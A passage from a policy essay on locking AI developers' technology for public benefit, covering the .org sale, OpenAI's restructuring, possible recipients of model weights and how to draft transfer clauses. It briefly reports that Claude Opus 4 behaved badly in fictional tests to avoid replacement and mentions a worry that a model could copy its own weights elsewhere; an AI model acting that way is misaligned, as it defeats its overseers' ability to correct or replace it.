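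Founders could reduce the problem by requiring the organisation to report every transfer or licence of its main technology to an outside monitor within a few weeks. The monitor would then know when to act, and the organisation would know when the deadline for a challenge had passed. California gives its attorney general ten years to enforce a charitable trust. For OpenAI's 2019 transfer, that period could run until 2029, but the state is unlikely to sue after agreeing in 2025 not to object to OpenAI's restructuring.

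### How ICANN stopped the .org sale

Officials had much more success with the .org internet domain, which many charities use for their websites. The nonprofit Public Interest Registry has run .org since 2003 under a contract with ICANN, the Californian nonprofit that coordinates internet domain names. In November 2019 the registry's parent, the Internet Society, agreed to sell it to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, for $1.13 billion (Murphy, 2020, *"Dangerous precedent" as ICANN rejects $1.13 billion .org buyout*).

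The sale would have turned the registry into a for-profit company with a $360 million loan to repay. The Internet Society would have received an endowment of about $1 billion for its own work. A lock on value would probably have allowed the sale at a fair price, because the money would have stayed with a nonprofit.

But the registry's contract required ICANN's written approval for a change of control, which ICANN could not unreasonably withhold. California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, supervised ICANN because it was a Californian nonprofit. He demanded information from ICANN in January 2020 and urged it in April to refuse approval. In *Proposed Ethos Capital Takeover of .ORG Registry Agreement* (Becerra, 2020), he criticised the deal's secrecy and debt, and Ethos' lack of a track record in running a registry. He also asked why the Internet Society had not invited competing bids.

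Ethos had tried to reassure critics with promises like those 2U made when it bought edX. The registry would limit price rises until June 2027, and a new council could veto changes to its policies on censorship and users' data. ICANN was not convinced, because the registry's board would have approved the council's members, and ICANN would have had to enforce promises that the nonprofit registry had kept through its own structure.

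ICANN refused its consent on 30 April 2020. ICANN's *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020) says Becerra's letter was a factor but did not decide the matter alone. Becerra had also threatened to take "whatever action necessary", so it is hard to know what ICANN would have done without him. Ethos called the refusal a dangerous precedent. The Internet Society's president complained that ICANN had taken too long and overreached, according to CircleID's *ICANN Board Rejects the Proposed Sale of .ORG to Ethos Capital* (2020).

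Attorney General Becerra was in a much stronger position than Musk would be four years later. The sale was a single public event that needed ICANN's approval to close, so Becerra could press ICANN to refuse without having to sue the seller. ICANN would also receive none of the sale price, whereas OpenAI's foundation would profit from a sale it had to approve.

An AI developer would be harder to control in this way because it normally owns its model weights, while the registry only had a contract to run .org. A public body could get similar power by owning the weights, licensing them to the developer, and keeping the right to refuse any change of control.

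### Britain's regulators

In Britain, people who suspect that a community interest company (CIC) has broken its asset lock can complain to the CIC Regulator instead of going to court. The Regulator can intervene if misconduct, a threat to the company's assets, or a failure to serve the community seems to require it.

The Regulator of Community Interest Companies (CICs) rarely opens formal investigations. Its *Complaints about community interest companies* (2023) says they should happen only "on rare occasions in extreme circumstances". It gives no case numbers, though Preston reported that there were none in 2024–25. The Regulator does not normally confirm that an investigation exists or publish the outcome. The low number could mean that CICs generally respect the lock, or that nobody looks closely enough to find breaches.

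The Regulator also cannot overrule a decision that directors lawfully make within their powers. It could act if a CIC gave its AI model to a director's friend, but probably not if the CIC sold the model to a careless buyer at full price.

The FCA's power to order restitution works well when a community benefit society is missing money, but officers cannot restore control of a model that a buyer has already copied.

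### Six ways around a lock

An organisation can lose control of its technology without breaking its asset lock. The table shows six ways this can happen and the rule that would prevent each one.

| Way around the lock | How it works | Rule that would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the purpose | The board rewrites the mission so that it permits a sale or a closed product | An outside body must approve amendments, and the old purpose still binds existing assets |
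| Moving assets into a subsidiary | The parent keeps shares while an unlocked company gets the technology | The lock binds every company the organisation controls, through that company's own articles |
| Granting an exclusive licence | The organisation keeps legal ownership, but a private company gets the commercial use | An exclusive licence, or handing over a copy of the weights, counts as a sale |
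| Issuing new shares | New investors reduce the public body's percentage of the votes and future profits | The public body keeps a fixed share of the votes and can buy enough new shares to keep its percentage |
| Surrendering a special share | The holder gives up its veto | The holder needs a regulator's consent, and the share passes to a named successor if the holder closes |
| Letting staff leave for a rival | Researchers rebuild the technology elsewhere | Confidentiality duties and trade secret law protect files and secrets, but no rule can keep the staff |

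OpenAI took versions of the first three steps before Musk sued. It dropped its open-source wording in 2020, a year after moving its technology into the for-profit business. Its 2019 agreement with Microsoft also included an exclusive licence to commercialise one model for a year, during which OpenAI could not open-source it. No court has ruled that any of these steps broke OpenAI's lock.

If a foundation owns 26% of a company that then issues 25% more shares to other investors, its stake falls to 20.8%. The stake keeps its value if the investors pay a fair price, but the foundation has less voting power and a smaller share of future growth. OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's founders have protected their control with special classes of shares, but these do not stop their portion of the profits from shrinking.

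The hardest problem is that staff can leave. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board used its legal power to dismiss Altman. Most of the company's employees then threatened to move to Microsoft, and Altman returned within days. The board had kept every formal right it needed to control the technology, but could not have used the technology for long without the people who built it.

Trade secret law offers only limited help. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a judge dismissed xAI's claim that OpenAI had stolen its secrets, because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to take them. Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple* reports that OpenAI has since alleged that a former employee took confidential files about an unreleased product to Apple. California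 also refuses to enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. A charity can require staff to document their work and pay them to stay through a handover, but it will still lose some of what they know.

### Should anyone be able to change a lock?

A lock that nobody can change may bind an organisation to a mistake. OpenAI's early promise to seek to open source its technology could have become such a mistake. Publishing a model's weights might seem generous when the model can only play games, but reckless when it can help someone make a biological weapon.

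Musk proposed a permanent order holding OpenAI to both safety-first development and open research, with the court supervising any product release or fundraising that affected those commitments. If a model were too dangerous to publish, the two commitments would conflict and a judge would have to choose between them.

A strict lock can also leave a developer without enough money. By 2017 OpenAI's founders believed that building AGI would cost more than donors would give. If they had been unable to change the structure, OpenAI might have stayed a small research charity while less cautious companies built the leading models. Nobody can know whether the public would have been better off.

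But the people asking for flexibility may profit from it. In private notes from September 2017, while the founders were discussing a for-profit structure, Brockman wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" By the trial his stake was worth about $30 billion, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). That is a good reason to give the final decision to someone with no financial interest in it, though it does not prove the change was wrong.

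The best compromise is probably to make the ban on private gain permanent and let an independent body approve changes to everything else. Denmark similarly requires official permission to change a foundation's charter. Cy-près is too slow for this because a court normally has to wait until the original purpose has failed.

An independent body can make mistakes too. In 2019, the year before it blocked the .org sale, ICANN removed the price caps on .org domain names. It had received more than 3,000 comments against the change and six in favour.

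## Which bodies should receive the technology?

A dissolution clause has to send the technology somewhere. A developer could leave its model to another charity, a university, a national laboratory or agency, or an international organisation. It could also publish the model or delete it. Five tests help to compare these options:

- **Fit with the mission.** Would the recipient use the model for the purpose the developer promised to serve?
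- **Ability.** Can it pay for computing power and staff, and keep thieves from copying the weights?
- **Independence.** Could a company, a rich donor or a politician take it over?
- **Accountability.** Who can find out what it does, and stop it?
- **Survival.** Will it still exist in 20 years, with the same purpose?

The test of ability is harder for some jobs than for others. Storing a model costs very little. Running it for the public takes data centres and engineers. Training a better successor can cost billions of dollars, which many bodies that could store a model safely could never afford.

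### What campaigners wanted for OpenAI's assets

In January 2024, about seven weeks after OpenAI's board tried and failed to remove Altman, the consumer group Public Citizen (2024) asked California's attorney general to investigate whether the nonprofit still controlled its business. The group argued that if the nonprofit had lost control, the state should dissolve it and move its assets to other charitable uses.

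Public Citizen wanted the investors in OpenAI's business to pay the full value of the company, and the money to endow one or more foundations for AI ethics and safety. The investors, rather than a charity, would have kept the technology, as under any lock on value. The letter dealt mainly with the price. The nonprofit had reported assets of about $18.5 million, while a planned sale of employees' shares valued the business at $86 billion. Public Citizen argued that investors should pay for the nonprofit's control as well as its stake, because a company free to put profit first might be worth far more.

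In April 2025 Fred Blackwell of the San Francisco Foundation and leaders of other Californian nonprofits, foundations and unions sent the attorney general a *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). They asked the state to sue OpenAI, block its planned restructuring, and transfer its charitable assets to independent nonprofits. They wanted a valuation of at least $97.4 billion, the amount Musk and other investors had offered. One signatory ran the California Endowment, which was created through the conversion of Blue Cross of California.

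The petitioners also said the recipient had to be fully independent of OpenAI and have a strong board, relevant skills, good internal controls and a track record. Hardly any charity could meet all of these criteria for advanced AI, because most people who know how to run leading models work for the companies that build them. Ai2, the Seattle nonprofit that publishes its models, may come closest, but it works on a much smaller scale.

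In May, OpenAI argued in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that there was no conversion to stop and no need for a new recipient, because it had by then agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. It also said that the nonprofit's charitable assets were mainly equity in the business. On that view, an independent charity would have received shares and no model weights. The petition's list of remedies did not single out the models either.

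OpenAI also argued that donations could never have paid for enough computing power and staff. GPT-3, released in 2020, needed more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released two years earlier. OpenAI had an obvious interest in making this argument, but it is a strong reason not to expect a charity to build leading models from donations. The argument is much weaker against a charity that would only run an existing model or keep it safe.

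Transferring the nonprofit's controlling interest would have avoided much of the problem. The new charity would have controlled a working company with its own revenue, engineers and computing contracts. The weights would have stayed where they were, but different people would have had the final say over them. The biggest risk would probably have been a mass resignation like the one OpenAI's staff threatened in 2023.

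### Sharing the profits instead

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies promise to donate part of their profits if those profits ever become extreme. It suggests a threshold of around 1% of the world's economic output. The world now produces well over $100 trillion a year, so a company would need annual pre-tax profits of more than $1 trillion to reach it. A separate body, called the distributor, would receive the money and spend it for the common good.

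The clause would share wealth but leave the technology with the company. A developer that went bankrupt would owe nothing under the clause, and one that earned $1 trillion could still sell its model to anyone. The body distributing the money would need expertise in giving it away, but not a secure data centre.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American directors could lawfully sign a windfall clause because a windfall is so unlikely that the promise has a low expected cost. This argument would be weaker for a promise to give away the model on winding up, since companies close far more often than they earn $1 trillion.

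### Another charity or a university

Another charity is legally the simplest recipient. American tax rules allow it, and a state attorney general would continue to supervise the assets. A charity can have almost the same purpose as the developer. But most charities lack the money to run an advanced model, and a single donor who funds the work may gain control in practice. When TTAM bought 23andMe, TTAM's founder provided all of its funding and ran it.

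The recipient would also need its own lock on the model. Otherwise it could accept the weights and later sell them to a commercial laboratory at full price, as long as it kept the money in charitable use.

A university is more likely to survive, and its researchers could study the model and its students could learn from it. A 2025 California law provides for planning a public computing cluster called CalCompute, preferably within the University of California. Such a cluster could help a university run a donated model.

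Secrecy would be harder for a university, which depends on open publication and a flow of visitors and students. Universities have also sold technology when it became expensive, as Toronto did with Connaught Laboratories and Harvard and MIT did with edX. A university would therefore be a better home for a model that is safe to share than for one that needs guarding. However, universities have managed secret laboratories successfully when a government owned the assets and paid the costs, as in the American atomic programme.

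### How the atomic bomb passed to a civilian agency

The US Army ran the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. At midnight on 31 December 1946, the Army handed the project to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* had created the AEC that August and directed the President to make the transfer.

The Truman Library's copy of *Executive Order 9816*, the order that carried out the handover, lists what passed to the Commission:

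- all nuclear material that could fuel a bomb, and all atomic weapons and their parts;
- the plants, laboratories and equipment;
- technical information, patents and contracts;
- everything else that belonged to the Army's Manhattan District, apart from any items the Secretary of War asked to keep and the Commission or the President agreed to leave out;
- the District's civilian staff, with military staff on loan.

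This was a transfer in kind of a whole organisation. The District had more than 5,000 workers of its own and its contractors had more than 50,000, according to *Report to the Congress by the United States Atomic Energy Commission* (Lilienthal, Bacher and colleagues, 1947). The contractors stayed, with General Electric still running the plutonium plants at Hanford and the University of California the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. The Commission told the District's staff to carry on as before, made the Army's district engineer its acting deputy general manager, and kept General Leslie Groves, who had led the project, as a consultant.

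The new commissioners first met on 13 November, seven weeks before the handover. They could move that fast because the Army kept everything running while they toured the sites and arranged the details. Even so, the wait since the end of the war had done some damage. According to a history published by OSTI, the US energy department's technical information office, Groves' most serious short-term problem was keeping staff, particularly at Los Alamos, where many scientists wanted to return to civilian life. A bankrupt AI developer would probably lose people faster, and it would have no equivalent of the Army to fund it during the transfer.

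Congress attached several safeguards to the transfer:

- The President appointed the five commissioners with the Senate's approval. They could hold no other job, and the President could remove them for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.
- Nine civilian experts advised the Commission on science. A separate military committee could take its objections to the Secretaries of War and the Navy, either of whom could refer them to the President.
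- A joint committee of nine senators and nine representatives oversaw the Commission, with no more than five members of one party from each house. The Commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed".
- The government had to compensate private owners for nuclear material and patents that it took. An owner who rejected the offer received half of it at once and could sue for more.

Groves objected that the bill to put the bomb under a civilian agency had weak security rules and gave the military too small a role, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes how last-minute changes added heavy punishments for spreading nuclear secrets, against the wishes of many scientists who had supported the bill.

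The archived encyclopedia article *United States Atomic Energy Commission* dates the agency's end to 1975. It had lasted less than 30 years, but other federal agencies took over its work. A government department may be an uncertain recipient over several decades, but the state it belongs to is usually fairly safe.

The precedent is a weaker guide to payment, because the government already owned almost everything it transferred. There were no shareholders to pay and no creditors asking for an auction. A government that wanted a private AI company's models would have to buy them, or take them and pay compensation.

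### Has the old owner really given the model up?

The 1946 Act made all nuclear material in the United States the Commission's property and, after 60 days, made it a crime to possess any without permission. The Commission could lend material to researchers and recall it from anyone who used it unsafely.

A government could pass a similar law about the weights of a dangerous AI model, but enforcing it would be much harder. Producing bomb material took enormous plants, but a set of weights fits on a few storage drives. The seller, its cloud provider and a licensee such as Microsoft could each keep a copy. An inspector can check the copies that the seller declares and watch them being deleted, but nobody can prove that no others exist.

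The Act could not recover information that had already leaked either. The physicist Klaus Fuchs had given the Soviet Union details of the bomb before the Commission took over. When weights are transferred, it is therefore easier to ensure that a public body has the model than to ensure that nobody else does. That may be enough if the aim is public access, but keeping a dangerous model out of private hands requires a transfer before copies spread.

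### The danger of giving it to a government

A state agency does well on money and security but can do badly on independence. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was independent of the Army and of business, but not of the President. Under section 6 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, it could make bombs only with the President's consent, which had to be renewed at least once a year. The President could also order it to deliver weapons to the armed forces, so civilian control left the final decision about atomic weapons to one person.

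An advanced AI system could concentrate power in more ways than a bomb can. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes mass surveillance, propaganda and police-state oppression among the risks of such systems. A ruler needs the cooperation of officials, soldiers and police, who can refuse an unlawful order, and this check could disappear if AI systems did their work.

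Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what would happen if the first AGI project gained a decisive advantage over everyone else. A company would be the least likely owner to end up ruling, because its government could monitor it and step in. But if a company did end up ruling, its chief executive or largest shareholders would hold the power, and company boards are not designed to restrain rulers. A government project would at least start with democratic institutions, but no more powerful body would oversee it. Forethought therefore favours a project controlled by several democracies, so that the others can resist if one becomes authoritarian.

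That argument assumes a very rapid jump in AI capabilities, and Forethought holds its conclusions only weakly. It also applies to few dissolutions, because a developer that closes or fails will rarely own the most powerful model. An older model would add little to what a major government can already build or buy. The danger is greatest when a developer closes while it leads the field, or when a state without strong AI of its own receives a model suited to surveillance.

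The AEC's safeguards would reduce the risk but need additions. A legislature could require its own approval before the agency used a donated model for policing, intelligence or war. It could also give courts and outside inspectors access to records of how officials used the system. A committee that only hears about misuse afterwards, as Congress's joint committee might have, would be a weak defence against a government that uses AI to stay in power.

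### An international organisation

An international body would make it harder for one government to misuse the model. A mission to benefit humanity would also fit an international body better than a national agency, which answers to one country's voters. But a suitable international body is hard to find. CERN has the technical skill but must publish its results, and Forethought's international AGI project is only a proposal.

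Scher and colleagues propose a different kind of body: a technical one that would coordinate restrictions on AI training and check that countries followed them. It would operate under an agreement, led by the United States and China, to prevent the creation of superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than people at all mental tasks. The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for this.

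A body like that could plausibly look after a dangerous model, since it would already have inspectors, secure data centres under observation and a mandate to prevent misuse. It would be a poor choice to run a popular AI service. A dispute between the United States and China might also leave it unable to make decisions, though this matters less when the recipient's main job is to keep a model locked away.

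A body limited to a small group of democracies can agree more easily, but countries outside it may see the transfer as a threat. Forethought cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join its proposed project, the figure was 31%. This supports some caution about giving every country an equal vote, though 31% is still high.

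International organisations are also hard to hold to account. Many have legal immunity, and Intelsat's rivals complained that nobody could sue it. A developer that chose such a recipient would need a members' assembly or independent auditor with real powers to oversee it, because a court might not be able to.

### Release to everyone

Publishing a model's weights removes the need to find a trustworthy owner. No donor or politician can take exclusive control of a model that anyone can download, and public access doesn't depend on one institution's survival. But the benefits go mainly to people who have the hardware to run the model, and somebody still has to maintain the software.

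Anthropic keeps its best models closed, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*. The disagreement is about which models meet that condition.

No one can recall a model after its release, even if it turns out to be dangerous. Testers may find it harmless, but other people may later combine it with better tools or retrain it for something the testers never tried. An outside body with no stake in the result should therefore test the model before release, checking both how it behaves with its safeguards on and what a determined user could turn it into.

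Publishing the weights also ends the trade secret that gives them most of their legal protection and resale value. A developer with unpaid debts would harm its creditors by publishing, and they would probably ask a court to stop it. Publishing works best for a solvent organisation, or for an older model that no buyer would pay much for.

### Preservation and deletion

Deleting a model makes sense when it is too dangerous to publish and no available recipient can guard it. Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, imagines a company that releases a model and then discovers that the model is extremely good at helping people build biological weapons. Keeping the weights might then be reckless, since outsiders could steal them or the AI could copy them elsewhere.

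Deletion has drawbacks too. It destroys evidence that investigators might need after an accident, and researchers lose the chance to learn why the model was dangerous. The training data, the code and the people who built the model remain, so a rival or a later owner could create something similar. Like a transfer, deletion covers only known copies.

A charity's directors would also need to explain why they had destroyed something valuable. They could do so more easily if the founding documents made safety part of the mission.

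Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of every model it has released to the public, and of future models it uses heavily internally, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic wants to avoid permanently losing options, to support research on old models and to allow for the possibility that models have interests of their own. It also cites safety, because in tests using fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 behaved badly to avoid replacement when it had no acceptable way to object. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full retirement process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

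A later document, which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, makes an exception for extreme cases, such as a legal duty to delete the weights. In it, Anthropic also promises to look for a way of keeping the weights if the company itself comes to an end. That promise names no recipient and sets aside no money. What happens next would depend on how the company ended:

- **A merger.** If a buyer absorbed Anthropic and dissolved it as a separate company, the minimum period would arguably be over, even though the models might still be in daily use.
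- **Bankruptcy.** The weights would be part of the estate, and the trustee could sell them. A general public promise would probably not bind the buyer unless the court or the sale contract repeated it.
- **A solvent closure.** The board could look for an archive, but the shareholders would have a claim on anything valuable.

Old models are the easiest to save because they sell for little and are cheap to store. The blog post *Model weight preservation* reports estimates from three chatbots, each of which put the cost of storing one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at less than $100 a year. These are rough guesses, and guarding the copy would cost far more than storing it. Still, a national archive or a charity could afford to preserve a retired model that poses little danger, even if it could never afford to offer the model to the public.

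The same post questions whether keeping a single copy would do much for a model, even if the model had interests. It compares this to preserving a dead person's DNA, which would not keep that person alive. It also describes Haggstrom's worry as fairly compelling and suggests that a promise with safety exceptions is more believable than an absolute one. A developer should therefore decide in advance which dangers would justify deletion and who would judge them. Otherwise, a liquidator might have to choose between a promise to preserve the weights and a good reason to destroy them.

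### Choosing between them

None of the candidates passes all five tests.

| Recipient | Fit with the mission | Ability to run and secure it | Independence | Accountability | Likely survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another charity | Potentially very close | Usually weak, unless it also gets the working company or an endowment | Good on paper; donors may dominate | Attorney general, often with few resources | Uncertain |
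| University | Good for research and teaching | Strong on research; weaker on secrecy | Fairly good; depends on funders | Trustees, and legislators if it is public | Very good |
| National laboratory or agency | Good for safety; less so for a global mission | Strong, if the legislature pays | Good from business; weak from political leaders | Legislature, auditors and courts | Good for the state, less so for the agency |
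| International organisation | Good for a global mission | Unproven for AI | Good from any one state; members may deadlock | Often weak, because of legal immunity | Depends on continued agreement |
| Release to everyone | Good if the aim is access | Users supply their own computing; no security | Nobody can capture it | None after release | Excellent |
| Secure deletion | Good only if the aim is to prevent harm | Needs little, apart from checking for copies | Complete, if no copy remains | Depends on independent witnesses | Permanent |

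Which body should receive a model depends mostly on how dangerous the model is. If independent testers consider it safe, releasing it publicly is probably best, with a charity or university looking after the code. Nobody then has to trust a single owner, and a public body can still use the model.

A powerful model that people can use safely under supervision needs an owner with money and staff. If the company that holds the model is solvent, an independent charity that takes over its controlling shares could keep the business together. If the company is failing, a national agency is more likely to have the funds and security to take over.

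If a model is too dangerous for ordinary use, a government laboratory could keep the weights offline, and other bodies could have the power to block any attempt to run them. Deleting the weights would be better if nobody could guard them properly, or if the only government able to do so was likely to abuse the model.

Dividing the work among several bodies may be safer than looking for one ideal recipient. The US Atomic Energy Commission owned the bomb programme, universities and companies ran it, and a committee of Congress oversaw it. An AI model could similarly have a public owner, an expert operator and an outside body with a veto over dangerous uses. This would slow some decisions, but a politician who gained control of the owner would still need the operator's staff and face the outside body's veto.

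## How can a clause be written so that the technology itself passes to a public body?

A clause that leaves a developer's "assets" to a national laboratory will usually give the laboratory money, because a liquidator can sell the model first. To transfer the model itself, founders have to define it, list the events that trigger the transfer, and arrange for someone to pay the developer's debts. They also need to back the clause with a legal device, such as an option to buy or a licence granted in advance, because a developer that has run out of money or received a very good offer may not keep a bare promise.

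### The assets

The clause should define the technology to include the model weights, the code that trains and runs the model, the data, the patents and any written know-how. It should also cover later versions, including any model the developer trains from the old weights or on the old model's outputs. Otherwise the developer could move its customers to a slightly better model and leave the public body with the old one.

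Vaccine funders have dealt with a similar problem. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) is a nonprofit that pays companies to develop vaccines and takes rights over the results. CEPI's *Annex A*, from a contract with the vaccine maker Valneva, covers every relevant right the company owns or controls, including improvements that exist on the day CEPI can first use its licence. It excludes rights that the company's other contracts bar it from granting. Some such exception is unavoidable, since a company cannot give away what belongs to its suppliers, but this exception would let a company shrink the funder's rights by signing restrictive contracts.

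The Gates Foundation's *Grant Agreement* (2024) with Switzerland's medicines regulator is stricter: it required the regulator to confirm that it had kept enough rights to honour the foundation's licence. An AI developer could promise that every new licence it takes for data or an underlying model will allow a transfer to the named recipient, though some suppliers would refuse or charge more.

The clause should also require the developer to hand over the files, not only assign its legal rights in them. Morgan Lewis points out that copyright may not protect material that AI produced without enough human authorship. If AI wrote most of a developer's code, an assignment of copyright might transfer very little.

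### The triggers

Five events could start the transfer, and each needs careful wording:

- **Dissolution.** The trigger should be the board's decision to close. By the time the state issues the final certificate, the liquidator will have sold everything.
- **A sale of material assets.** This has to include exclusive licences and copies of the weights. The test should be whether the model is leaving, whatever share of the company's assets it makes up.
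- **A change of control.** Without this trigger, a buyer could get the model by buying the company's shares.
- **Loss of charitable status.** Tax officials may revoke an exemption years after the problem began, so the first official notice is a better trigger than the final ruling.
- **A date.** Nobody can dispute whether a date has arrived, but investors will pay little for a business that must hand over its main product in 2035.

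CEPI's *Framework Partnering Agreement* (2019) with the German company CureVac lets CEPI end the contract and keep its licence if someone takes control of CureVac without CEPI's consent. The new owner can prevent this by confirming in writing that it has the money, skill and commitment to carry on and will meet CureVac's obligations. An AI developer's investors would probably want a similar exception. The recipient would then need the right to check the buyer's assurances about security.

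The list omits insolvency because an American bankruptcy court would almost certainly disregard that trigger. An earlier warning sign, such as cash falling below six months' costs, is also risky because the bankruptcy rule covers terms that depend on a company's "financial condition". A failed security inspection, or the departure of most of the security team, would be a safer trigger.

### Who receives, who decides and who pays

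The clause should name one recipient and at least two substitutes, in order, and require a transfer in kind before any liquidator can offer the technology for sale. Founders should also check in advance that each body could take over the technology. Law Insider's *Trusted Collaborator Sample Clauses* reproduces CEPI wording that requires a company, when CEPI asks, to propose another organisation that is able and prepared to take over the work. CEPI can propose one too, and neither side may unreasonably refuse the other's choice. An AI developer could also have the recipient load and run the model once a year as a rehearsal.

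Someone also has to certify that a trigger has occurred. The developer's board might delay, and the recipient might certify too early. ICANN makes this decision easier for internet domain names by relying on measurements. It can replace the company that runs a domain ending such as .wed if the ending's public lookup service fails for more than 24 hours in a week, according to the industry news site Domain Incite. An independent monitor for an AI developer could use similar tests, such as a missed security report or a copy of the weights on an unapproved server.

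The clause needs to set a deadline for resolving disputes over whether a trigger has occurred. CureVac's contract gives arbitrators a fixed period to decide, and during an outbreak CEPI can use its licence while they deliberate.

Founders are most likely to leave funding out of the clause. The recipient has to cover any debts that the developer's cash cannot, and then pay for security, computing and staff. ICANN requires new domain operators to post a financial bond that would pay for an emergency replacement. In 2023 its board refused to exempt companies that run a domain only for their own brand, because ICANN would have had no fund to draw on if one of them failed. An AI developer could post a similar bond. It could also agree never to borrow against the weights, and to keep its debts below its cash plus the amount the recipient has pledged.

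The last part of the clause governs amendments. At Anthropic, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the Long-Term Benefit Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and the required majority grows over time, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. This protects shareholders from bad trustees. In a technology clause, the same rule would let a buyer acquire enough shares, delete the clause and take the model. Requiring an independent monitor's consent to amendments would prevent this.

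### Ownership outside the company

The most secure arrangement is for a separate body to own the technology from the start and license it to the company that runs it. A buyer of the company then gets only a licence to the technology, and the company's creditors cannot sell the technology because the company does not own it.

The internet's central registries are a working example. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) keeps the master lists of internet names and numbers, and ICANN operates it. When the US government gave up its oversight in 2016, the plan required ICANN to transfer IANA's trademarks and domain names to an entity independent of the operator. The IETF Trust's *IANA Intellectual Property* describes how the trust, which holds property for the internet's technical standards community, took them on. The trust then licensed them back to ICANN under a set of agreements summarised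 by Africa's internet address registry (AFRINIC, 2016). ICANN had offered to accept a licence and operational control of the iana.org domain for as long as it remained the operator (Crocker, *ICANN Statement re IANA Intellectual Property (IPR)*). The internet community could therefore change operators without buying back the name.

The trust received only the names, not the staff or systems that do the work. An AI trust could be worse off if it owned last year's weights while the company trained a successor for itself. To prevent this, the licence would have to assign every new version to the trust. The transfer also has to happen early, while the developer is solvent, because a bankruptcy trustee may be able to reverse a recent gift.

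A weaker version keeps the technology in a limited liability company (LLC) that the developer owns, with a rule that nobody else can become a member without a public body's consent. Ramsey (2022), in *Tenth Circuit BAP Holds that Section 541 of the Bankruptcy Code Doesn’t*, describes a case in which such restrictions bound a bankruptcy trustee who wanted to sell a bankrupt man's LLC interests. The court held that bankruptcy law brings the interests into the estate but does not free them from restrictions on a later sale. It did not consider whether the trustee could avoid the restrictions by treating the LLC agreement as a contract and assigning it. The rule would also give little protection if the LLC itself went bankrupt, because the technology would then be part of the LLC's own bankruptcy estate.

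### Options and reversions

A right of first refusal lets a public body match an outside offer. A purchase option is stronger because the public body can start the purchase itself after a trigger event, at a price set by formula.

American housing law suggests a useful formula. Investors in low-income housing can keep their tax credits even if a nonprofit, the tenants or a government agency has a right of first refusal over the building. After 15 years, the holder of that right can buy the building for little more than the outstanding debt and the taxes on the sale. Investors accept this because the tax credits have already rewarded them. However, some investors have fought nonprofits in court over whether the right applies before an outside buyer has made a genuine offer. An option to buy avoids this dispute because it doesn't depend on an outside offer.

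CEPI's *Equitable Access Framework* (2023) describes a milder right, the "first right to fund", which lets CEPI be first to pay for further development, manufacture and use of a vaccine but doesn't oblige it to. A government could use the same right to keep a struggling AI developer open while it arranged a transfer. But a public body can use a right to buy or fund only if it has money available.

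A reversion clause returns title to whoever supplied or paid for the technology if the holder breaks a condition. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets American universities own inventions they make with federal money, but the government can take title if a university fails to report or claim an invention on time. The government can also force the owner to license the invention to others, a power called march-in.

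In August 2025 the US Department of Commerce told Harvard that it was starting to use both powers. MBHB's *From Technology Transfer to Takings Clause* calls this step unprecedented. The patents could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Higher Ed Dive.

A reversion suits a model that a government paid for. If a developer trained the model with its own money, there is nobody for the title to go back to, and a court may treat the clause as a simple promise to give something away. Transferring title also does not transfer the know-how behind a patent or delete the developer's copies of a model.

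### Special shares

The US government received a special share in U.S. Steel in June 2025 as a condition of approving Nippon Steel's $14.1 billion takeover. The share has no economic value, but it lets the government appoint one director and block certain decisions, including moving production and jobs abroad (Fortune, 2025). Within three months, the Trump administration had used this power to stop a plant in Granite City, Illinois, from being shut down (Paoli, 2025).

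The Granite City case shows that a veto can work quickly, but the holder of a special share can only block a decision. If a government blocks the sale of a failing developer's models and does nothing else, the developer keeps the models and keeps losing money until a bankruptcy court takes over.

### Licences granted in advance

A developer can grant a public body a licence to its technology when they sign the contract, but allow the body to use it only after a trigger event. The developer then doesn't have to transfer anything during a crisis, when creditors and buyers would object.

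Under its contract with CureVac, CEPI promised up to $34 million for work on an automated system for making mRNA vaccines. CureVac kept ownership but immediately gave CEPI a worldwide, royalty-free "public health license". CEPI can use it if, for example, CureVac fails to do the agreed work without a good scientific reason, declines to respond to an outbreak, or cannot make the vaccine at an affordable cost. CureVac must then immediately release the materials that another manufacturer needs.

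The licence covers only listed diseases and some new ones, and CureVac could exclude new diseases in which it had a commercial interest. The materials for other manufacturers leave out CureVac's method for optimising genetic sequences. An AI developer could ask for similar limits, such as a licence for safety research and public services but not for a competing product. It would also try to hold back its best training methods, which the recipient would need to build a successor.

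The Gates Foundation's licence needs no trigger. The foundation receives a permanent, irrevocable right, which it can pass on to others, to make, use and sell whatever the grant produces and any earlier technology needed to use it, as long as the purpose is to provide affordable access. The licence must survive any transfer of the technology, and the grantee must hand over the technology promptly on request. This is the better of the two models for an AI clause because nobody has to prove that the developer has failed.

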